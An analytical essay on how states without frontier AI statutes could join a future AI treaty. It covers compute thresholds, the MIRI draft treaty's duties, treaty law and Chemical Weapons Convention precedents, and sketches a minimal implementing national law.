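# States Without Frontier AI Laws as Parties to a Future AI Treaty

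## What a frontier AI treaty would ask of states, and which states lack the law for it

A frontier AI treaty is a proposed agreement under which states would limit or supervise the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. No such treaty is in force, and the talks under way at the end of 2026 fall well short of negotiating one. But researchers have drafted texts detailed enough to show what joining would involve. A state that joined would promise to forbid some AI training, allow other training only under certain conditions, report on the chips in its territory, let inspectors in, and stop work that breaks the rules.

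Private companies do nearly all of that work, so a government could keep its treaty promises only if it had legal power over them. Several states that host AI developers or large data centres, or may soon, have no statute that gives them that power. The main examples are the United Kingdom, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. South Korea is a useful comparison because its statute is binding but limited. No treaty is in force yet, so any claim about what these states would need depends on which duties are assumed. This section therefore sets out the duties first.

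The United States and China lead the field and could block any treaty between them, but even if they agreed, developers in other states could eventually catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, it estimates that the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses by researchers who favour a halt, but the concern doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because developers can rent or build data centres wherever there is power, capital and a willing government.

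### Training runs and how to measure them

The AI models behind today's chatbots consist largely of parameters, billions of numbers that determine what output a model gives for a given input. The developer sets these numbers by training the model on a huge body of text and other data, using thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. The chips repeatedly compute the model's prediction for a piece of data, measure the error and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. This computation, called a training run, goes on for weeks or months. The first long run is called pre-training. In shorter runs afterwards, called post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, write software or work through long problems. The company may then use the model internally for some time before releasing it, or never release it.

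The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) A common rule of thumb for pre-training is that total FLOP equals roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of data tokens (words or pieces of words). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP per second. A company with 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of that peak would finish the run in about 17 days.

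Regulators like this number because a developer can estimate it before the run starts, and because a very large total requires a great many chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. There is no comparable advance estimate of how dangerous the finished model will be. But the number is only a proxy for capability. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data make models trained with the same computation more capable each year, so a fixed threshold allows increasingly capable models. For this reason, they favor low thresholds that can be adjusted.

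### Where the talks stand

The United States and China have agreed to a dialogue on AI, but none of the steps described here limits training. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the dialogue would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. China's foreign ministry described a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the work had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as also expecting the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Later that month Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that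 use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Even an AI incident hotline between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would depend on national law. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring the major companies to report serious incidents. Without that requirement, a government may never receive the warnings it is supposed to pass on. Inspections and stop orders would depend even more on domestic law, so a state with no AI statute would have greater difficulty carrying them out.

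A wider group of governments signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine heads of state or government, including those of the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Norway and Bahrain, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. That commitment depends on an authority with powers over developers, and the British and Japanese governments have not created one for frontier training. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the document lacks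 teeth. The group is right about its legal force, since the declaration is a political statement with no penalties and no ratification procedure.

The United Nations has aimed at something broader and looser. At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. He wants it in place by next year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. By the time of his call, 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris text, according to President Macron, who wanted agreement to its principles to become a condition of market access. The Bridgetown summit aimed to find common principles and methods that states could adapt to their own systems,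 rather than to adopt a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Those systems are uneven, with about 500 incident-response teams across high-income countries and six across low-income countries, according to a UN envoy at the summit.

Ahead of the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in December 2026, a White House official said the United States would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). A treaty with inspectors needs such a body. Britain, which has no frontier AI statute, takes over the G20 presidency in 2027.

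The one live campaign for binding AI negotiations concerns autonomous weapons, though readers sometimes mistake it for a campaign for a frontier AI treaty. In September, ministers and UN officials called for talks on a legally binding instrument, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The instrument would govern what armed forces deploy but not the training of general-purpose models.

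### Two model treaties

No official treaty text exists, so this section uses two models of a treaty as its standard. They differ greatly in severity, so the duties they share help show what almost any serious treaty would require.

The first is a licensing treaty, a simplified model based on the many proposals for governments to license AI development. The parties agree on a threshold of training computation. Each party makes it unlawful to start a run above the threshold without a licence, appoints an authority to grant or refuse licences, and declares the licensed runs and the facilities that host them to a treaty body. Inspectors may check the declarations. If a developer breaks the conditions of its licence, the authority suspends the licence and the run stops. Frontier development continues under this treaty as long as each government is satisfied with the precautions. Scher and colleagues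 reject the approach for that reason. They think nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values, so a licensing authority would have no sound basis for granting a licence.

The second model is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a cap-and-monitor agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The draft is on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The drafters write that they are not well-versed in international law and that their numbers are best guesses, so the numbers deserve less weight than the structure, which borrows heavily from nuclear and chemical arms control.

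The draft sorts training runs into three bands.

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without oversight from the treaty body.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state must report the run before it starts to a new International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). The report includes all the training code and an estimate of the total computation, and agency staff get supervised access to the data. Thirty days of silence from the agency count as approval, though the agency can keep extending the period, subject to appeal. During the run it may demand copies of the model, and it may order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities.
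- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the state must ban the run. The agency's Executive Council can make exceptions, for medical technology or self-driving vehicles for instance, by a two-thirds vote.

The ban on post-training begins at a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, and any further training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training. A company could therefore keep running its existing models but could do relatively little to improve them.

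These limits are very low by current standards. The 100-billion-parameter model in the example above would use six times the compute at which the ban begins. Scher and colleagues, whose paper uses the same main thresholds, estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and neither was the most capable model of its time. Existing frontier statutes start much higher. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, while California's statute and South Korea's safety duties begin at 10²⁶. A state that copied California's threshold would have no rule for training runs up to a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit.

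The draft also regulates hardware, because a state must know where its chips are to know what people train on them. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with a combined capacity greater than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work jointly over a network. Two ordinary eight-chip H100 servers total exactly 16 and fall outside the definition, but adding a third in the same building would bring them within it. The drafters estimate that 16 such chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rules would apply to universities and mid-sized companies as well as the largest companies.

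The cluster limit fits the training limits fairly well. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore complete a run that should be reported, but would struggle to complete a prohibited one unless several owners secretly pooled their machines. The draft forbids such pooling, and a state would have to detect it.

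A party would have many more obligations on chips. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, it must find all covered clusters in its territory, move them into declared facilities and send the agency a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers. It must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips, even a domestic one. The agency verifies chip use continuously and on site. If it can't tell whether chips are being used for permitted work, they must be powered off. The Executive Council can order a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site by majority vote, and the host state must grant access within 24 hours.

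Some provisions directly affect domestic law. Each party must create or empower a national agency that can penalise banned research, such as work on more efficient training methods, and must "enact or amend legal statutes as necessary" to allow those penalties. Each party must also protect people who report violations, and any contract term that would silence them becomes void.

Staying outside the treaty would also have drawbacks. By default, parties would not sell AI chips to non-parties. As a last resort, the draft authorises "protective actions", including cyber operations, against any state that is developing superintelligence, whether or not it has joined. A Gulf state that depends on imported chips would have a strong reason to sign, and so to legislate.

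It is less clear how much say such a state would have. The website draft creates a 15-member Executive Council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. The 2025 paper starts with a council of only the United States and China and leaves room to add others. In the website draft, the agency's Director-General can change a FLOP threshold immediately for up to thirty days, after which the Council must approve the change. Under either arrangement, a government could be bound to apply a threshold it had no part in choosing.

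Different as the two models are, they need the same five powers from national law.

| Duty | Licensing treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit | Training above the threshold without a licence | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, post-training above 10²³ FLOP, and banned research |
| License | National authority decides before each large run | Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP wait for the agency's approval or 30 days of silence |
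| Declare | Licensed runs and the facilities that host them | Runs from 10²² FLOP, all covered clusters, and chip transfers |
| Admit inspectors | Checks on declared runs and facilities | Continuous verification on site, and challenge inspections at 24 hours' notice |
| Stop | Suspend the licence and halt the run | Obey pause orders, halt runs above the cap, and switch off chips that nobody can verify |

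The "license" row covers more than one arrangement. In the MIRI draft, an international agency gives the approval, and the state must make the company wait for it. A national authority that could only receive notifications would be of little use here, because the company could lawfully start training before the agency approved it.

### Five tests for a binding frontier rule

Governments and companies have produced a large number of AI principles, codes, pledges and laws. Many of them concern safety, and few would let a state carry out the duties above. A binding frontier rule, in the sense used here, is a legal duty on the developers or hosts of frontier AI that applies because of what they build or run, with a sanction behind it. Five tests pick it out:

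1. **Force of law.** Does a statute, or a regulation under one, impose the duty?
2. **Named addressee.** Does it fall on an identifiable developer or data-centre operator, rather than on "stakeholders" or on the government itself?
3. **Frontier trigger.** Does it apply because of frontier development, for instance because a run passes a computing threshold?
4. **Stage.** Does it cover training, internal use or only release?
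5. **Sanction.** What can the state do to a company that disobeys?

The fourth test matters more than it may seem, because much existing AI law starts to apply only when a product reaches the market, while both model treaties apply before training begins. A strict law on releases could pass the other four tests and still leave a state unable to stop a training run.

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to assess severe risks across a model's life, including before and during training where appropriate, to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. The commitments are fairly strong on paper because they apply to named companies (including G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both from the United Arab Emirates),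 address frontier AI, and cover training. But they are voluntary and contain no sanction. A company that broke its promise might conceivably face a consumer-protection case for misleading the public, but the training itself would remain lawful.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is more elaborate, but the result is much the same. President Trump signed it with executives of six companies, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers: controls inside the company, a team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The controls cover training as well as deployment. According to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, the companies have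 since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to convene the board committee by 31 January 2027.

A future statute could adopt much of the Accord's mechanisms, but the Accord is not a law, and it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that Trump called it morally binding, which is a fair description of its legal weight. The Accord fails the first and fifth tests. Its auditor also works with the company and owes no report to a national authority that could pass it on to a treaty partner.

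The third case, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is a real treaty, but it fails for nearly the opposite reasons. The Council, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union signed on the first day, and Japan and Canada followed in February 2025. The convention takes effect after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, and it binds only states that ratify.

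The convention requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harmful uses of AI. Each party chooses whether to apply those duties to private companies or to take other suitable measures. The convention sets no computing threshold, and it largely excludes both research and development on systems not yet available for use and activities that protect national security. A government that has signed it can correctly say that it already has a binding AI treaty, but a state could ratify the convention, comply in full and still have no means of halting a frontier training run.

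### The states surveyed

The European Union, California and New York have statutes aimed at frontier developers, and South Korea has a more limited one. New York's act takes effect in January 2027. The table below shows the position of the main states surveyed.

| State | Frontier work or computing it hosts | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind's headquarters and offices of American developers | Voluntary testing by a government institute |
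| Japan | Domestic model developers and data centres | Framework law without penalties |
| South Korea | Domestic developers, including Naver and LG, and data centres | Binding statute with safety duties above a computing threshold |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, and a very large data-centre campus for OpenAI and others | No binding frontier rule |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, a state-backed AI company, and data centres for foreign customers | No binding frontier rule |
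| Canada | Cohere, a developer of language models | Voluntary code; a federal AI bill lapsed in January 2025 |
| India | Large data centres, existing and planned, and domestic developers | Government guidelines |

Where the last column is empty, another state may still control the chips. The Straits Times reported that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Such rules can severely constrain a data centre in the Gulf. But the US government can change them or grant exceptions without asking the host state, so the host cannot offer them to a treaty body as its own means of compliance.

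## Why a treaty does not bind AI companies until a national law does

A government that joins a frontier AI treaty makes promises to other governments. The companies that train the models promise nothing. The argument that such a state needs a statute has four steps:

1. A treaty creates duties for the states that join it.
2. Companies answer to national law, so a treaty duty reaches them only when national law imposes it.
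3. A state cannot excuse a breach of a treaty by pointing to its own law.
4. A state that joins without the necessary law therefore breaks the treaty, either as soon as the duty applies or when a company first does what the treaty forbids.

The rules on breach come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980). Article 26 makes every treaty in force binding on its parties, and Article 27 bars a party from using its internal law to justify a failure to perform. So a British minister could not answer a complaint about a forbidden training run by saying that Parliament had never given her the power to stop it. Article 46 makes a narrow exception for consent that manifestly broke a state's own rules on who may conclude treaties, but this does not help a state that only lacks a statute. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, but governments generally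 accept these rules as custom that binds every state.

The wording of the duty determines when a state without a law breaches the treaty. If the treaty requires each party to prohibit training above a threshold, a state without that prohibition is in breach even if it has no data centres. If the treaty requires only that no such training run take place on a party's territory, a state with no law complies until someone starts a run there. The MIRI draft requires parties to enact or amend statutes where necessary, so a state that legislated late would be in breach before any company had done anything wrong.

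### Dualism, monism and self-execution

Countries differ in how treaties take effect in domestic law. In dualist systems, such as those of the United Kingdom, Canada and India, courts treat treaties and national law as separate and apply a treaty's terms only after the legislature has enacted them. In a monist system, a treaty becomes part of national law once the state has ratified and published it. The Netherlands is the standard example, and Japan and South Korea also give ratified treaties domestic force.

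Even a monist state may need a statute, because its courts can only apply a treaty provision that is "self-executing", meaning complete enough to decide a case. "No person shall train a model above 10²⁴ FLOP" might qualify, but "Each party shall prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP" would not, because it leaves the state to choose the offence, the court and the penalty. The duties in both model treaties are instructions to states, so most of them would not be self-executing anywhere.

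A treaty can bind a country internationally without being enforceable in its courts, as the American case *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows. In 2004, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must review the convictions of about fifty Mexicans whom the authorities had not told of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. The Supreme Court agreed that the United States had this duty internationally, but held that the treaties behind it were not self-executing, so they needed legislation to take effect in domestic law, and the president could not give them that effect by himself. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the Mexicans, in August 2008, and the International Court found in 2009 that the United States had breached its obligations. A president who promised other countries to halt a training run could likewise lack the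 legal power to make the company comply.

Even if a monist state joined a treaty whose rules addressed companies directly, prosecutors would still need a law that defines the crime and sets the penalty, since most constitutions forbid courts to punish anyone without one. Officials would need legal authority to refuse a licence, with grounds for refusal and a route of appeal. Inspectors would need a power of search to enter a data centre against the owner's wishes or copy a model's parameters, as well as rules on handling trade secrets.

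The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, has long dealt with both kinds of legal system. In its *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003), the OPCW asks most parties for the full text of their implementing laws. It asks monist parties instead for the specific measures they have taken, so they cannot answer by citing ratification alone. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), national legislation or regulations must provide for, among other things, licences for plants that make the most tightly controlled chemicals, access for inspectors and protection of confidential information.

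### Could a government manage without a statute?

A government might reply that it can control a handful of companies without a national law. Frontier developers need land, grid connections, imported chips and visas, and the state has a say over all of these. Some Gulf developers are state-owned. A minister could telephone the chief executive. Only a few sites in any country could host a frontier training run, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention has to cover a large, scattered industry. This objection holds for some treaty duties.

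Declarations are the easiest duty to impose without new legislation. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute for directing industry in the interest of national defence, to require developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. But the order only required reports, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A treaty partner would want a duty that lasted longer than one administration.

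Contracts with a cooperative company could go further. The lease for a data-centre campus could require the tenant to admit inspectors and, much like a licence, forbid training above a threshold without the government's consent. But a contract binds only those who sign it. The MIRI draft's chip rules would reach universities and mid-sized companies, and no government has a lease with all of them. Challenge inspections are even harder to secure by contract, because the owner of a secret site is the least likely to have agreed to be inspected.

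A government could sometimes stop a training run quickly by ending a lease, invoking emergency powers or cutting the electricity where it owns the utility. That might be enough for one reckless run, but it is a poor way to enforce a cap that has to hold for years, including years when nothing looks urgent. Emergency powers usually require an emergency and expire soon. British emergency regulations, for example, lapse after 30 days unless ministers make them again. If a government cut off a company's power without legal grounds, the company could sue, and a foreign investor might claim compensation under an investment treaty.

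A government cannot impose a general prohibition through contracts or informal requests, because neither can make something a crime for everyone in the country. Informal control is also hard to prove to other governments, which can read a statute and see whom it covers but cannot check a private understanding between a minister and a chief executive. Partly for this reason, parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention must report their implementing measures. By July 2025, 159 of the 193 parties had given the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons the text of some or all of those measures.

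A government without a statute could probably declare the country's largest training runs, arrange visits to companies that cooperate, and stop a single run in a crisis. It could not forbid training generally, license developers who had not signed an agreement, or search a building whose owner refused. These measures are best suited to the months between joining a treaty and passing the law, though the history of weapons treaties suggests that this period can last years.

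### The record under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, is the closest precedent because it too regulates private industry through declarations, licences and inspections. Article VII requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids states to do, and to make violations a crime, as a US government account republished by Iran Watch explains. The criminal law must also cover the party's nationals abroad. Each party must designate a national authority and tell the OPCW what measures it has taken. A state is therefore bound first and legislates afterwards, as *National Implementation Measures*, a guide for governments by the London organisation VERTIC, describes.

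The OPCW has counted the results for more than twenty years. In the table below, the figures up to 2005 come from the OPCW's *Report on the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005), and those for 2006 and 2009 come from its *Report to the Conference of the States Parties at Its Fourteenth Session* (2009). The rest come from the 2012 and 2025 editions of the annual overview. "Complete law" means legislation that covers everything on the OPCW's checklist at the time.

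| Date | Years in force | Parties | With a complete law | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | 5½ | 145 | 39 (27%) | 106 |
| October 2003 | 6½ | 154 | 51 (33%) | 103 |
| October 2005 | 8½ | 174 | 59 (34%) | 115 |
| 2006 | 9 | 181 | 72 (40%) | 109 |
| August 2009 | 12 | 188 | 86 (46%) | 102 |
| July 2012 | 15 | 188 | 88 (47%) | 100 |
| 2013 (new checklist) | 16 | 189 | 107 (57%) | 82 |
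| July 2025 | 28 | 193 | 130 (67%) | 63 |

For ten years the number of parties without a complete law hardly changed, because new states joined about as fast as existing parties finished legislating. The jump in 2013 was probably due more to the new checklist than to new laws. The checklist is the minimum for a state with no chemical plants to declare. It covers definitions, controls on listed chemicals, prohibitions, penalties, application to nationals abroad, a power to make regulations, and a national authority.

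Even the latest figures may overstate the parties' progress, because they rely on governments' own reports. When a government doesn't reply, the OPCW generally keeps its old grade. A complete law may also be hard to enforce. Some of the 59 parties that had one in 2005 still lacked the detailed regulations they needed to do so.

The 2003 plan of action was the OPCW's main attempt to speed up national legislation. It set November 2005 as the date by which every party should have its legislation, offered help with drafting and called for regular progress reports. By then, only eight more parties had a complete law, although the number of draft laws on which OPCW staff had advised rose from 36 to 152, and the number of parties making some progress on legislation rose from about 100 to about 150. The member states then adopted the OPCW's *Follow-up to the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation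 of Article VII* (2005), which set new dates. If a state missed those and stayed silent, the Executive Council would consult it and ask it to put matters right, but there was no penalty.

Thirteen more parties had complete laws by 2006, and some may have needed the plan's help, though twelve had completed theirs in the year before the plan existed. The plan clearly led governments to draft laws, but the figures don't show that it made parliaments pass them any faster.

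Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention met the easiest duty first, which was to set up a national authority. By July 2025, 192 of the 193 had one, all but Somalia. A government can meet that requirement by naming one person as a point of contact, as the OPCW noted in 2012. Only 118 parties had full provisions on access for inspectors. Some of the others have no plants to inspect, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a treaty body that counted national authorities would learn little about what they could do.

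### Why the laws came late

Some of the reasons the OPCW gave in 2005 for delays in passing national laws apply mainly to poorer states, such as war or a shortage of people who could draft the law. Others could delay any government. Officials had to explain the treaty to ministries and industry before drafting could start. Elections and changes of government sent bills back to the beginning, and bills that reached parliament competed for time with other business. Twenty years later, the OPCW was still reporting poor coordination between ministries and drafts stuck for years.

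Rich countries were among those late to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention in national law. Belgium, which has a large chemical industry, had only a final draft awaiting ministers' approval in November 2005, according to an OPCW addendum (2005), and its law was still incomplete in 2009. The United States became a party in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998. Morocco, a party since the convention took effect, published the law that filled the last gap in its legislation in October 2011.

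Updating a law can take as long as passing it. In November 2019 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add chemicals to the most tightly controlled list, and the change bound all of them from June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm that the change had taken effect in the national law of only 82 parties. In some of these it took effect automatically, because the statute referred to the treaty's list instead of copying it. Under the MIRI draft, a FLOP threshold could change overnight, so a state that wrote the number into an act of parliament could immediately fall out of compliance.

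The comparison with chemicals has limits. A party with no chemical industry can leave its law unfinished at little risk to anyone, and far fewer countries host frontier AI computing than chemical plants. Under an AI treaty, the overall percentage of parties with finished laws would therefore matter less than whether each host country had one. But a large training run takes weeks or months, so even one host that finished its law as late as Belgium did would leave time for dozens of runs.

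### Biological weapons and Resolution 1540

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, imposes a similar duty but has much weaker means of ensuring that parties fulfill it. Article IV requires each party to take any necessary measures, in accordance with its constitutional processes, to prohibit and prevent the development and possession of biological weapons on its territory. It doesn't expressly require a criminal statute, and the convention has no body like the OPCW to assess national laws. Outside groups have partly filled this gap. VERTIC (2012) compiled regional statistics from its own surveys of legislation and urged the parties to improve their laws. The monitoring project CBW Events described a treaty without effective implementation as "essentially just a declaration of intent" after a meeting of the parties in August 2025.

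Even an international duty that no state can decline can be slow to produce national laws. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds every UN member without ratification. It requires all states to adopt and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors such as terrorist groups, according to WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal 'shows Security Council flexibility'* (2022). By March 2023, 185 states had sent the Council's committee a first report on their measures and eight had not, according to a statement by its chair that the United Nations published. These figures cover only reports, and a state can report that it has done very little. A year earlier, almost eighteen years after the resolution was adopted, the chair had told the Council that gaps remained and that full implementation was "a long-term task", according to another United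 Nations text.

### Three entry rules for late legislators

The drafters of an AI treaty could deal with late legislators in three ways.

The treaty could refuse to admit a state until its implementing law was in force. No party would then be in breach merely because it lacked a statute, and the other parties could read the law before relying on it. But the state would remain outside the treaty while its parliament debated the law, and a company could train models there without putting any state in breach. A government that wanted to attract developers would therefore have a reason to prolong the debate, unless staying outside carried a serious penalty, such as the MIRI draft's default ban on chip sales to non-parties.

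A treaty could let a state join at once and give it a fixed period, such as a year, to pass its law. The treaty would gain members sooner, and governments could tell their parliaments that the country had already made a commitment. But the 2003 plan of action shows the risk of setting a deadline without a penalty. The treaty could suspend chip sales to any party that missed the deadline, until its law took effect. The period would also have to be long enough. The MIRI draft allows 120 days to move chips into declared facilities. To meet that deadline, a government would need legal power over the chips' owners, and few parliaments could grant it in time without an emergency procedure.

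Applying a treaty provisionally makes a state's international duties begin sooner, but where companies own the AI chips, the state still needs a national law to bind them. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states apply a treaty before it enters into force if the treaty says so or the negotiating states agree. Unless they arrange otherwise, a state can end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to join. Syria applied the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally for a month in 2013, and inspectors arrived before it was formally a party. The Syrian government owned the weapons, so it could open its depots without passing a law.

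Governments may deal with the gap between a treaty and their national laws by promising only what those laws already allow. They did this with the GATT, the world's main trade agreement, which they applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. They promised to follow most of its rules only as far as their existing legislation allowed. Under a similar clause in an AI treaty, a state with no frontier AI law could let a training run continue and truthfully say that it had done everything its existing law permitted.

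Provisional application makes more sense for things a government already controls, such as public contracts, state-owned developers and chip export permits. A treaty could apply to those from signature but still require states that host many chips to pass laws before becoming full parties. States with few chips could join immediately and pass their laws within a fixed period, because a delay there would leave much less computing power outside the treaty's rules.

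## The smallest national law that would meet the treaty

A law that implements a frontier AI treaty can be fairly short, because the treaty supplies much of the technical detail and ministers can put most of the rest in regulations. The law needs a definition of the regulated activity, a prohibition, a licence, declarations, a national authority, inspection powers, a power to stop work, and rules on sharing information. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 has similar rules for chemicals in about forty sections.

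The minimum here is the least law a state would need to perform its treaty duties. Each of the eight elements is needed for at least one duty in the MIRI draft, the cap-and-monitor text on the *If Anyone Builds It* website. Good policy may call for more, such as rules on who pays when a model causes harm, but a state could join the treaty without them. The "initial measures", the OPCW checklist for chemical weapons laws, are a minimum in the same sense, and parties with declarable plants need more.

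The later version of the draft, in the paper by Scher and colleagues, uses the same article numbers, so the references below apply to both versions except where noted.

### Defining and forbidding the activity

The law's definition of training determines which work it covers. Article II of the MIRI draft defines training as any computing process that adjusts a model's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning on narrower data, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer's software rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. A vaguer definition might fail in court, because judges usually read criminal statutes narrowly and resolve real doubts in favour of the accused.

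The law needs to define its unit of computation as carefully as the activity it covers. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also proposes a ban that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, but it defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, meaning one on numbers stored as 32 binary digits. Developers now do most training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, so a company could argue that its operations didn't count. The MIRI draft avoids this by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in the format the developer used, whichever is higher.

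The thresholds belong in regulations, since nobody knows which ones a treaty would choose. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which give numbers. Their bans start at thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Licensing or monitoring of clusters starts at just over 16 H100s in one proposal, and at the equivalent of about 100 and about 1,000 H100s in two others.

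A statute could handle all of these in two sentences. The first would give the treaty's terms the same meaning in national law, and the second would let a minister set and change the numbers. According to the OPCW, some parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention already use a general clause like the first to adopt that treaty's definitions.

The prohibition makes it a crime to train above the treaty's cap, or above the licensing threshold without a licence. Without this prohibition, a developer that ignored the authority would have broken no law. Articles I and IV require each party to ban such training by anyone in its jurisdiction, so the offence has to cover universities and public bodies as well as companies. It should also cover a data-centre operator that knowingly supplies the chips. The law must also apply to the state's nationals and companies abroad, or a developer could rent computing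 power in a state outside the treaty.

One section could cover all of this, with a sentence for the offence, another for conduct abroad and a third for the maximum penalty. The MIRI draft expressly requires states to legislate for penalties only in Article IX, which concerns banned research. But a state could hardly claim that it didn't permit prohibited training if it had no way to punish it. Some treaties would require a wider offence. Miotti's text, for example, also bans possessing and using models above the cap, so merely keeping a downloaded copy would be a crime.

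### Permission and declarations

A licence lets the state refuse a run before it starts, or hold it back until the treaty body has approved it under Article IV. In the website draft, the treaty body's silence for thirty days counts as approval. Under Scher and colleagues' stricter version, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing at the training site, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. A national law could suit either version by providing that no licence takes effect until the treaty body has given whatever approval the treaty requires.

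If the law required only a notice, the authority would need legal grounds to stop work already under way. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield expects that national regimes may soon require risk assessments and approval before frontier runs, audits of data centres, and independent tests throughout training. A minimum act could leave most of that to licence conditions, but the act itself needs to require the licence, list the grounds for refusing or withdrawing one, and give the company a right of appeal. It should also forbid data-centre operators from starting a large training job for an unlicensed customer, since a country has far fewer operators than customers.

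The law must require developers to declare their training runs under Article IV and operators to declare their chip clusters under Article V, so that the state knows what is happening and where. If the state relied on developers alone, it would miss any who chose not to declare their runs. The register of clusters must identify the chips and show how they are connected to one another.

Compulsory declarations matter most for small clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, but sites with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. They suggest checking owners' reports against the sales records of chip makers and distributors, so the act should let the authority demand those records as well.

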